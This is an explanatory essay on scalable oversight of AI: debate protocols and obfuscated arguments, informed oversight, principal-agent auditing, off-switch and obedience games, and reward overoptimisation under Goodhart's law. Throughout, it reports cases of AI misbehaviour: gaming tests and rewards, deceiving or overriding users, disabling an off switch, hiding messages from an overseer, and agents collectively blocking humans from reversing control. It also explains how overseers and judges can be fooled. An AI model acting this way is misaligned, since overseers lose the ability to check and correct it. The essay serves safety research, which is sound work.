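*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would apply to the programmer with the tax code. Alice has written a large code change, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing each step. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the code change.

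The judge sees only one of many possible lines of argument. If every statement had ten possible replies, a debate of six statements could go a million ways. Irving and colleagues argue that one line is still good evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments when both sides have picked their strongest moves, just as one game between strong players is evidence about the best opening. They proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

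They handle long computations by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose Alice reports the result of a computation of 1,048,576 steps, and Bob, who has also run it, says she is wrong. At a minute a step, the judge would need almost two years of nonstop work to check everything. Instead, Alice states what the computer's memory held at the halfway point, after step 524,288. If Bob accepts this, they agree about the middle and disagree about the end, so the error is in the second half. If he rejects it, they agree about the start and disagree about the middle, so the error is in the first half. Alice then states what the memory held at the midpoint of the disputed half, and they continue in the same way.

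Ten questions reduce the dispute to 1,024 steps, and twenty reduce it to one, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. Alice and Bob agree on what was in memory before that step but not after it, so the judge carries out the step himself and sees who is wrong. Bob loses if he objected to a correct result from Alice.

A judge may not even have to follow the questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out the value at every point of the computation and Bob names one value that does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. The paper proves that any question that debate can settle can be settled by a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

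These results assume perfect play by all-powerful debaters. For real systems, Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they describe as an empirical matter. They also need debaters of about equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model, which makes the debaters equal but doesn't guarantee that either can find a given flaw.

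### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the halving procedure, Bob can always say which half is wrong because he has run the computation. A debater can't always locate an error this way. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when researchers tested debates between people on physics questions in 2020, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

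Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without revealing them, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. Alice claims it has none. She picks a suitable number X and splits her claim in two, saying that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows at least one half is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, she splits the half he picks again. The debate almost certainly ends at a small range with no factor in it, where the judge finds that Alice is right.

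A judge might catch this trick, because proving that a number has factors is much easier than finding them. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about a method that works in ordinary language. To defend a false answer, a debater picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. She argues for the sub-claim, takes it as given, and repeats. After ten rounds she has assumed about five substantial falsehoods, without knowing which ones they are, and can use them to defend nearly anything.

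The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. If an argument depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The judge also can't easily identify an obfuscated argument by sampling steps, because nearly all of its steps are correct, as all the steps in an honest argument are. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't justify to a layperson in an argument of reasonable length, because their confidence comes from experience and concepts the layperson doesn't have. If a model's knowledge is like that, the model may be no better than its opponent at finding errors in the long version of an argument.

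### What later protocols repair

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then points to one faulty step, and the judge checks it with at most one human judgement, however long the argument is. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

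It assumes that someone can write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the protocol, acknowledges that a model may solve a problem using shortcuts that people cannot judge, and that an argument they can judge may be impossibly long. For example, if that argument needs the square of the number of steps in the model's solution, a million-step solution becomes a trillion-step argument.

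In *prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, Alice can again break her claim into sub-claims, but Bob only has to estimate how probable each one is instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains or loses points according to how far off the estimate was. In the full protocol, they break that sub-claim down further, and a person judges the final one.

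Suppose Alice's main claim rests on 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater knows which, and the judge settles whichever one Alice picks. Bob gives each sub-claim a 99% probability of being true. This is consistent with his saying that her main claim is false, since he expects one of the 100 to fail. If Alice bets that his figure is too low, she gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average she gains 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, and betting that his figure is too high also averages zero. Bob can therefore admit that he cannot find the flaw without expecting to lose anything.

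But Bob can treat a correct argument the same way. If Alice has an honest proof in which all 100 steps are necessary, he can again give each step 99% and call the conclusion false, and his error on any one step is too small to earn her much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only in cases where she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities cannot greatly change the conclusion. They would rather reject some sound arguments than accept false ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes that the protocol also drops the original game's counterarguments, and lists restoring them as an open problem.

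The definition of stability in the first preprint made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the current version, dated July 2026. The mistake shows that authors can miss a flaw even in a short mathematical argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob may either pick a sub-claim to pursue or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at least one sixth of all the papers must be misreported, since 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a lie. After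 20 independent picks, the chance that he has caught none is at most about 0.3%.

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he instead objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. These rules guarantee that honest play is each debater's best policy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed only that a dishonest Alice would lose on average over many questions, if Bob could choose his strategy based on hers.

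Deep arguments are still hard to check. If each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims, Bob's chance of following the lies down through ten levels in one run may be as low as 1 in 4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576. Checking everything would be far worse, since ten levels with 99 papers under each item make about 10^20 items. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such a problem if it uses human judgement only as a black box, without any knowledge of how people judge.

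Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, dropped the second debater because they doubted that the two systems would be equal in ability or that one of them would be truthful. Their single prover can convince a weak verifier about a computation that relies on human judgement, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. The verifier can then check just a random sample of the judgements. They cite other researchers' proof that no such method works for all computations, because a result that depends on every judgement requires checking every one.

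In all of these recent protocols, with one debater or two, an honest prover's success thus depends on a tolerance for small errors. It is unknown how many real decisions have that tolerance, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important ones do not. Whether the tax code has it depends on what the programmer wants to know. The claim that the new code gives the right answer for nearly all customers is stable, and a large set of varied tests can support it, but an error in one rarely used rule is enough to falsify the claim that the code is right for every customer.

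### Tasks without an agreed check

All of these theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth, apart from random variation. A majority vote among several people can reduce that variation, but if most judges share a bias, debate trains systems to satisfy it. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes Alice's false opening statement might keep believing it whatever Bob says. They expected that a judge could sometimes check an inference full of words he doesn't understand, as a novice can check that a chess move is legal. But they left it to experiments to determine whether people judge well enough for the honest debater to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from the possibility that people cannot judge even the justification a superhuman system offers for its behaviour.

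The winner of a game is clear, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems come in the form of a game between two opponents. Laws are harder to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted New York State laws with a few key phrases that gave him great power. The legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not realise how much power they were giving him. The post proposes having an equally skilled opponent point out such phrases. The legislators would then have known what the laws did, but they would still have had to decide whether the laws were good.

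In the slides for a talk on the 2023 protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave their motivation as "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." This holds for factorisations, but not in general. *Informed oversight*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes cases in which even an overseer cleverer than the system cannot check its work. In one, a system is supposed to draw pictures of cats with no hidden messages in them. Drawing such a picture is easy, but someone with the right key can hide a message in tiny variations of colour, and an overseer without the key cannot tell that picture from an innocent one. The overseer has to give both the same score, so the scores do not discourage hidden messages.

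In another, less serious case from Arbital, a system hands over a half-finished Sudoku that is supposed to be solvable. The overseer may not be able to tell whether it is, but the system can prove it by showing the completed puzzle. Hidden messages are harder to check for, because their presence has a short proof but their absence does not. The programmer faces the same difficulty in checking that the new code has no deliberate back door. Arbital considers letting the overseer see the system's reasoning as well as its output, but that helps only if he understands how the system thinks.

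Correct answers can also do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules may still disclose, through the transcript, information the operator wanted kept private. Control has then failed, even though oversight succeeded in leading the judge to the right answer.

The halving procedure also breaks down when chance plays a part, because it assumes that each step has one correct result. If the steps are coin tosses, Alice can report 20 heads in a row, and no single toss looks suspicious even though the whole run has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Irving and colleagues had no general solution. The 2023 protocol solves the problem when Bob can challenge the probability Alice assigns to a step and the judge can test it by sampling that step repeatedly. But nobody can repeatedly sample a pension reform or a new tax system, which a country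 tries once and whose results arrive over decades. The judge has to compare forecasts instead, and he may be no better at that than at making the plan.

### Foreseeing a win without the moves

You can sometimes predict how a plan will turn out without being able to assess the plan itself. AI researchers credit this point to Vinge and usually explain it with chess. If you could predict every move a much stronger player would make, you could play as well as he does. You can't, but you can still be confident that he will beat you. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above his opponent should score about 91% of the available points on average. The calculation uses only the two ratings, which come from past results. Irving and colleagues make a similar observation about Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate professional moves can still watch a game and conclude that the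 winner is probably the better player.

An overseer can therefore rely on a system without following its reasoning, as people do with chess programs. But the prediction depends on a long record of similar tasks and an agreed way of telling who won. Tax software may build up such a record over years of audits, while a system that drafts a country's first law on some new technology has none. The prediction also applies only to the goal the system is actually pursuing. If that goal is to pass the company's tests, the programmer can expect a strong model to pass them, but he learns little about mistakes the tests do not cover. If the system is working against him, the same reasoning gives him grounds to expect that he will lose, but not to predict how.

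## Principals, agents and the argument from precedent

Whether a system works for or against its operator depends partly on what it gains either way. Economists study the same question in people with the *principal-agent* model, in which a principal, such as a shop owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, to act for him. ("Agent" here can mean a person.) The manager wants some things the owner doesn't, and she knows more than he does about how hard she worked and why sales fell. Ordering her to do her best would achieve little, because he couldn't tell whether she had. He has to find terms of pay, checks and punishments that make it in her interest to do roughly what he wants.

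### Audits

Suppose a worker gains 1 by cheating on a job if the owner doesn't catch her, loses 5 if he does, and gains nothing extra by working honestly. The owner audits a quarter of the jobs, and an audit detects cheating 80% of the time, so he catches 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of cheating. Cheating then brings her 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than honest work, so the owner deters her without checking most of her jobs.

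This fails if she is so much better at the job than the auditor that an audit detects cheating only 10% of the time. Even if the owner audits every job, cheating brings her an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4. He could still deter her by raising the penalty above 9, but only if the auditor does better than chance at telling good work from bad. An auditor who is guessing condemns honest work as often as dishonest work, so the honest worker risks the same penalty as the cheat, and no penalty can deter cheating.

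A developer cannot fine an AI model, but the same calculation applies to training, which makes behaviour more or less common according to its score. If undetected cheating scores 1, detected cheating −5 and honest work 0, then at a detection rate of 10% cheating scores 0.4 on average, and training would make it more common. Whether training discourages cheating therefore depends on how often a weak overseer detects it in a strong system, which only experiments can measure.

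### Hanson, Christiano and the literature on agency

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether agency problems get worse as agents get smarter. The dispute began with a scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate. He suggested that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure, and that these measures would gradually diverge from what people want. Some systems would also seek influence for themselves, and eventually people would be unable to recover if many of them failed at once.

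The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this does not fit the large literature on agency. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when more of what they know and do is hidden, results are noisier, they are harder to replace, or they can coordinate more easily. But he wrote that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Most models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the principal's losses in them are usually modest. Hanson found it plausible that if AI doubles the value of an activity, it roughly doubles these losses too, which would still leave people better off. He suspected that a twelve-year-old king choosing someone to run his kingdom would do better with a more capable agent.

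Much of this argument depends on the words "all else equal". A more skilled agent can usually hide more, and hidden information is the first difficulty on Hanson's own list. The two workers in the audit example are equally rational, but the owner can deter only the one whose cheating he can detect. The perfectly rational agents in economic models also tend to choose from a few actions that the principal already knows.

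In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) looked for models of the situation Christiano had in mind. After consulting several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the others assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot show how often a machine would find a harmful action that nobody had considered.

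They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high *agency rents*, meaning what an agent gets beyond the pay needed to hire her. He said it did not. AI systems might collect ordinary rents for years and later use the resulting influence against people. In the same way, an employee might use her wages to buy a gun and shoot her employer, and the harm to him would not be an agency rent.

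Hanson answered in the comments that real employers are also unaware of much that their staff could do, and that economists would have had every reason to model this if it caused large losses that the usual models missed. Carlier said that the economists they had asked thought such models too simple to teach much, and Hanson pointed out that supply and demand is simple too. He is right that a gap in the literature isn't evidence of a coming disaster, but because hardly anyone has varied the capability gap to see what happens, it isn't evidence of safety either.

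### Sanctions, rivals and contracts

The literature lists conditions that keep human agents in check, and machines may not meet them. One condition is that the principal can withhold something the agent wants. Carlier and Davidson suggest that access to computing power could take the place of a wage. Withholding it would work as a sanction only if the system wants computing power and cannot get it elsewhere.

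Another condition is that the principal can turn to a rival. Competition among AI systems might be fierce, because copying a program is much easier than training another person. But copies of one model are likely to share its faults, and a principal can replace one agent with another only if he has not handed everything over to all of them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared a fully automated economy to one in which people have delegated the work to 100 billion employees. He said that people would then have no other options, and that the employees could collectively stop them from reversing the decision.

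The models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) answered Hanson's example of the young king with real ones. Richard III, then Protector of England, deposed Edward V and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists see modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. A commenter objected that he had picked only the failures, and that the useful comparison is how often advisers depose child rulers versus adult ones. Neither gave such figures, so the examples show that an agent can ruin a weaker principal, but not that the weakness was the cause.

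Carlier and Davidson expect contracts with AI systems to be enforceable wherever people use such systems, since people would soon notice if the contracts were unenforceable and stop using the systems. This is doubtful if breaches are hard to detect. Another commenter thought legal contracts were irrelevant, because people direct a machine by setting its goals, which the machine then enforces on itself. That solves the problem only if the stated goals cover everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that human contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. A contract for a crop of peas, for instance, may not specify who pays if the peas are rotten. A court can settle that by working out what the parties must have meant, but a machine that follows its stated goal has no court to fill in what the goal leaves out.

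### The off-switch game

Economists take the conflict of interest between principal and agent as given, but a machine's designer can try to avoid it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants only what is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

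Suppose a model whose goal is to do what is best for a company has written a change to the company's tax code. It estimates a 75% chance that the change is worth 4 and a 25% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average. Waiting for review by a programmer who always judges correctly is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because he stops the change whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such a programmer, waiting is never worse than the model's other options, and is strictly better whenever the model estimates that the action could be either good or bad.

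But the programmer may judge wrongly. If he is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 3 − 5*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as he errs less than 40% of the time. Suppose the model runs more tests and becomes 99% sure that the change is good. Acting at once is then worth 3.88 and waiting 3.96 − 4.04*e*, so the model waits only if he errs less than about 2% of the time. A system that learns more while its operator gets no more accurate therefore has less reason to wait for him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

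A designer could keep the machine artificially unsure, but in the paper's simulations this made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The paper also mentions that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and only then decide whether the action is good.

The game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removed that assumption and kept the others, including a perfectly rational human. In its example, an assistant has a program for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the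 program is worth 0.

| Value of running the program | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the program has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average payoff of 1 overall. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is rational and the two share exactly the same interests.

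If the assistant could tell her the type, she could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. But she would have to understand what it tells her, which a wide capability gap may prevent. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine that knows everything its user knows never needs to defer to her. They also found that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes backfires by making the best assistant defer less.

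### Obedience against autonomy

A designer could avoid these calculations by making the machine obey every order. Wiener doubted that a machine could be both fully obedient and fully intelligent, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what a person loses when a robot always obeys her. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. She values each action by its features, but the robot does not know how much weight she gives to each feature. Her orders are usually sensible, but she makes random mistakes. An obedient robot carries out the mistaken orders too. A second robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if she has just ordered a different one.

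Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot of the second kind, with a correct model of the person giving orders, never does worse on average than the obedient one. They also proved that such a robot always obeys only if she never errs. It can average out her random mistakes, which an obedient robot cannot do even when it knows better than she does.

The second robot can be biased if its model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a car's model of its owner might include her concern for time and fuel but not her fear of motorways. The car would then treat her order to take the country road as a mistake and override it every day. Repeating the order would not help, because nothing in the model could explain it. In simulations with ten actions, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot.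 Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also have it obey for a trial period while it checks whether each order, taken alone, makes sense under its model. If too many don't, the robot keeps obeying. This check catches only the gaps in the model that show up in orders, and a person who doesn't understand the task may never give the order that would reveal one. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

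*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step the AI system either acts alone or asks the human, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the system has asked and the human has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati left out any way to override a system that acts alone, to model cases where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive.

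They proved that, under certain conditions, a system that gains by acting alone instead of asking cannot harm the human by doing so. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the system and the human the same reward, so that whatever benefits one benefits the other. If each also has a small private reward, the guarantee weakens as the planning horizon lengthens. When each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the human could lose up to 400 times the largest private reward available in a single step.

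In one of their tests, the overseer could recognise lava on a grid but knew so little about the task that he could only pick safe moves at random. He and the AI system still learned to reach the goal without touching the lava. The other test used 144 tasks involving tools such as email and payment services, with 114 for training and 30 for testing. A language model played the human. After training, the AI system consulted the overseer at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. So an overseer who is much less capable than the system can still be effective if he recognises danger. But the experimenters had marked the risky steps and set penalties for them, and nobody has done this for the tax code.

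The games also assume that the machine was built to serve the person using it. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Phelps and Ranson object that the user of a ready-trained language model is rarely its designer, so the two may want different things from it. In their 2023 experiment, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their user's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites more recent evidence that such agents are willing to deceive people to pursue their own goals, and argues that economists' work on hidden information therefore applies to them directly.

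### Gorillas, mothers and clever staff

The models leave open how wide a capability gap a weaker party can manage in practice, so people on both sides appeal to precedent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped design the off-switch game, described the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and the future of gorillas now depends on what people decide. People did not have to hate gorillas for this to happen. Both this case and that of AI involve a wide and lasting capability gap, but like Vinge's comparison with rabbits, the precedent leaves out that people design AI systems. Russell used it to pose the problem, and his proposed solution is a machine like the one in the off-switch game, which is unsure what people want and tries to find out.

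Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said on BBC radio in December 2024 that a mother and her baby were about the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. The gap in intelligence in his example is very wide, and the mother's drives favour the baby, but the baby receives care without having control. A mother overrides her baby's wishes whenever she thinks she knows better, and the baby can neither judge her decisions nor correct her. If Hinton's proposal worked, people might be safe and well looked after without being in charge. Evolution also had millions of years to shape maternal behaviour, and many offspring died in the process.

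Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much less worried. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that everyone would be the boss of a staff of clever virtual people, and that this was no more threatening than managing people smarter than oneself, which he had often done and enjoyed. His experience is good evidence that intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to take over. But courts, wages and rival applicants help keep employees in check, and the gap in ability between a laboratory's director and its best researcher is small enough that the director can usually follow the researcher's work once it is explained.

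Besides the analogy, LeCun proposes building systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. When Hinton made his own proposal in 2025, LeCun replied that it was a simplified version of this one. Carlier and Davidson quote LeCun as saying that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". They point out that he could not use an economic model to check whether his terms covered every case.

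The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, reaches the opposite conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This claim is about current methods, whereas Yampolskiy claims that the problem has no solution. MIRI's precedent is the history of automation, in which machines have tended to pass human ability quickly and keep improving. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If other abilities develop like that, managers, courts and auditors would have little time to adapt to cleverer agents. But Go programs pursue nothing beyond the board, so they show how fast a capability gap can open, but not that the weaker side then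 loses control. MIRI's argument for loss of control relies on the further claim that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue the wrong goals.

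## How stronger optimisation enlarges errors in the goal

A slightly wrong goal may do little harm if a system pursues it weakly, but the same goal may do more harm if a stronger system pursues it. Suppose a company rates its tax software by how many of 50 automatic tests it passes. A mediocre programmer can raise that number only by fixing bugs. A system that searches thousands of programs may also find one that recognises the 50 test cases and returns the expected answers, but gets other customers' tax wrong.

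This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version doesn't specify whether pursuing the measure harder still does some good, which depends on the kind of error in the measure.

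### The best of many options

Suppose a system writes several versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true value plus an independent error. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and about two thirds of values between −1 and 1. If the system writes 10 versions, the highest score averages about 2.2. True value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the highest score. The chosen version is therefore worth about 1.1 on average and overrated by about 1.1. If the system writes 1,000 versions, the highest score averages about 4.6, so the chosen version is worth about 2.3 and overrated by about 2.3.

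Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. The errors average zero over all the versions, but a version is more likely to win if its error is positive, so random errors in the scores become a systematic overestimate of the winner. This happens even when no version cheats and the scoring of each one is sound.

Someone who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for the curse. In this example, halving every score removes the overrating without changing which version wins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Noisier scores make the search less useful. If the errors were twice as widely spread, the best-scoring of 1,000 versions would be worth about 1.4 and overrated by about 5.8. But searching through more versions would still improve the result, so the curse explains why people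 are disappointed with the winner but not why a harder search could leave them worse off.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result is different when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a program is scored by how many times faster it runs than the old one. A real improvement might double the speed, while a program that tampers with the clock could appear a million times faster.

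If, for example, the true values stay as before but the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*², the largest error among 1,000 versions averages about 56 and the second largest about 28. Nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3, so they hardly affect which version wins.

| Versions searched | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
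|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the search through 1,000 versions does little better than a random pick, and worse than the search through 10. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the true value, then among the options with the very highest scores, those that score higher tend to be worse.

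Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied this to the training of language models. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, an answer overrated by a million points raises the average score by 100 even if the model gives it only once in 10,000 answers. The model has then hardly moved from the original, and its answers are no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty makes the answers steadily better.

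Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched deliberately for overrated text, the highest-scoring example they found would have raised the average score by only about 0.03 if a model produced it 1% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but they thought that real errors are probably not independent of true value and that future reward signals could have heavier tails. Capping the score rules out the million-point answer, although a system can still reach the cap by cheating.

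### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a system is optimised more strongly for a proxy. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the true reward. They used this model's judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

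In both cases the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. They measured optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The fitted curves for the true score *R* are:

- Best of *n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's flaws lower it later. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best of *n*, the true score is 0.75 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1 at a distance of 2, and falls back to 0 at a distance of 4. A distance of 2 corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and a distance of 4 to choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* curve on searches of up to 1,000 answers,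 and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, because true value would then have kept rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers in the training data were usually better, the reward model may continue to give longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

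Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true score fell. The language model's size mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the proxy overrated it by almost the same amount. Greater ability did not magnify the error here, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that stronger models might not follow the same pattern.

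*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as its closest predecessor, and notes that they found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

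### Abler agents with the same flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a stronger link with ability. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. As checks, they varied training length, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

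In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept the other traffic fast but meant the car never finished its journey. Suppose there are 20 cars. If merging slows all of them to 50 km/h, the average is 50, but if one waits while the other 19 drive at 60, the average is 57.

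For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as agents became more capable. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. An operator who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Most proxies were still positively correlated with the true reward, so a good correlation in ordinary use doesn't show that a proxy is safe to optimise.

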